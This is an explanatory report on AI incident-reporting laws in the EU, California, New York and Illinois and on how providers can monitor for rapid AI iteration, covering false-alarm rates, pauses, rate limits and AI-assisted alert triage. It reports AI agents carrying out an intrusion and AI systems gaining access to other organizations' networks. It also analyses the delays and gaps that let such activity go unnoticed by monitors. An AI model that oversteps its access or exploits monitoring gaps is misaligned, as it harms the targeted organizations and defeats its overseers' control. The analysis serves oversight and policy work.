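For AI itself, the law relies mainly on reports that companies make after something has gone wrong. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its text, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives companies two days to file a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

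California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. New York will require them within 72 hours under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These deadlines all run from when the company discovers the incident, or in New York from when it has good reason to believe that one occurred. A company that doesn't notice an incident therefore isn't late in reporting it. OpenAI connected its agents with the July intrusion 11 days after their first recovered action. If an incident took equally long to discover and each law covered it, the deadlines would be as follows.

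| Rule | Days allowed after discovery | Days from the start to the report | Hourly rounds in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 | 14 | 336 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 5 | 16 | 384 |
| California | 15 | 26 | 624 |

Even in New York, most of the time would pass before the reporting period began. The company could stop its own agents on the day it discovered them, so a report is useful mainly for warning others and improving the rules.

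*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July intrusion fell below its reporting threshold. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED adds that nobody in government knows how often similar things have happened at companies that chose not to mention them. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, lists later disclosures that the law didn't cover either, including cases in which systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained access to other organizations' networks.

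The reporting duties in the New York and California laws may also not apply to some of the most capable models in use. Both laws define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California only encourages reports about smaller models. Anthropic's Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though the laws may count operations differently than he does.

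The European rule is broader, since it covers serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone gets hurt. But LawAI says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. The EU's enforcement powers are also new. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the Commission can demand information, gain access to models or have them recalled from 2 August 2026.

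All these rules respond to harm, and an AI can iterate very quickly without harming anybody. The closest thing to routine monitoring of experiments inside AI companies is a summary of risk assessments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the law's requirement that large developers summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If rapid iteration starts at a random moment in a three-month period, the next summary is due 45 days later on average, and an AI running one round an hour would have completed 1,080 rounds by then. The summary would cover the iteration only if the company had noticed it and considered it relevant.

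An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices. Dunne (2026) says no other US jurisdiction requires this. An auditor could find out whether a company reads its own alerts, but probably wouldn't be there when an important one arrives.

*Model evaluation*, which the EU AI Act requires for the most advanced models, measures what a model can do before or while people use it. It can't detect current misuse, but monitors can use the results to estimate how fast they need to act. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to write eight Firefox exploits, so anyone who wants to interrupt such work has to notice and respond within hours.

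There is little public evidence yet of how well incident reporting works. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the first yearly summary, which will leave out companies' names, is not due until January 2027. Since the July intrusion, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen its AI law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, says California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and will also have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

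### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that looks for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even if it is very accurate. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, where a session is one continuous use of a model. A detector flags 99% of harmful sessions (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions there are then:

- 100 harmful sessions, of which the detector flags 99
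- 999,900 harmless sessions, of which it flags 9,999

The share of alerts that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would add one correct alert. For half of the alerts to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 harmless sessions.

False alarms also lengthen the detection delay. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, checking the 10,098 alerts takes 1,683 hours. A company with a million sessions a day would need about 210 people working eight hours each to keep up. With 100 people, it would fall behind by about 5,300 alerts every day, and a correct alert could wait in the queue for weeks while the activity continued.

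These numbers are invented, and AI companies rarely publish the real ones. The result depends most on how rare harmful sessions are, which is also the hardest number for a company to measure.

### Combining signals

Rapid iteration gives a monitor many chances to detect it. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless sessions and 99% of harmful ones would raise, on average, one alarm for an account with 100 harmless sessions and 99 for an account with 100 harmful ones. If the company investigated only accounts with at least ten alarms in 100 sessions, a harmless account would have less than a one in ten million chance of being investigated.

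In practice, false alarms cluster, so they can't be treated as random. A security specialist who tests her employer's software all day may set off an alarm in most of her sessions. Combining those sessions makes the monitoring company more certain that she is doing security work, but not that she is doing anything wrong. To determine that, it needs a different kind of information, such as confirmation from her employer.

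Observers in different places can supply the evidence needed to catch rapid iteration. At Hugging Face, several signals together revealed the intrusion, though each alone may not have been convincing. A provider that sees hundreds of requests about one company's servers could ask that company whether it has hired someone to test them. The answer would settle the matter, but an AI might run many rounds of experiments before it arrived.

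### Letting a program respond

An automatic pause can start without waiting for a person to act. If the provider in the example held every flagged session for ten minutes, harmless users would lose 1,667 hours per million sessions, an average of six seconds per session. Closing the account behind every alert would do far more harm, because nearly 10,000 of the flagged sessions were harmless. Exchanges similarly use short pauses that start under published rules and end automatically.

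A ten-minute pause stops an experimenter only if somebody reviews the case within those ten minutes. Otherwise it makes the round ten minutes longer. Keeping the session closed until a review would solve that problem, but innocent users would have to wait in the same long queue.

A provider could also limit speed. If it made every round ten times longer, a two-day delay would allow a tenth as many rounds. The limit would slow legitimate work equally. The rewrite of Bun, which took 11 days, would have taken up to 110 days.

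AI can also shorten the queue. Suppose a second program reviews each alert, keeping 95% of the correct ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones. About 94 correct alerts and 500 false ones would remain, so 16% would be correct, and checking a day's alerts would take 12 people instead of 210. The company would miss six of the 100 harmful sessions instead of one.

The improvement depends on the second program making different mistakes from the first. If the same innocent details misled both programs, so that the second dismissed only half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be right. Catalini and his co-authors make the same objection to using AI to check AI-written work.

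The published cases suggest that AI helps with investigations. Hugging Face relied on it in July, and Anthropic says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze data from the espionage campaign. Neither company has published what share of alerts were correct. Reconstructing a known attack is also easier than recognizing one among a million ordinary sessions.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

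A provider has to keep records of a person's sessions to connect them, and somebody or some program has to read what the person wrote to judge an alert. In the example, 99% of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, and their conversations might include medical questions or business plans. A provider could keep only counts and times for most users and look at the content only after an alert. That protects privacy better, but the Bun rewrite shows that a provider can't tell an attacker from a busy programmer by speed alone.

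Customers of other services face similar risks, since a cloud laboratory that checks every order learns what its customers are trying to invent. Hugging Face had to investigate its intrusion with a model on its own computers, and it noted that this kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. It recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one. If a commercial model refuses to help during an attack, a smaller organization could lose several hours, and each hour gives the intruder time for another round of attempts.

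Regulators also have to protect what they collect. California lets only staff with a specific need see the reports on companies' internal use of their models, since a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. But other companies could use that account to notice the same activity sooner, and an anonymous yearly summary will give them few details.
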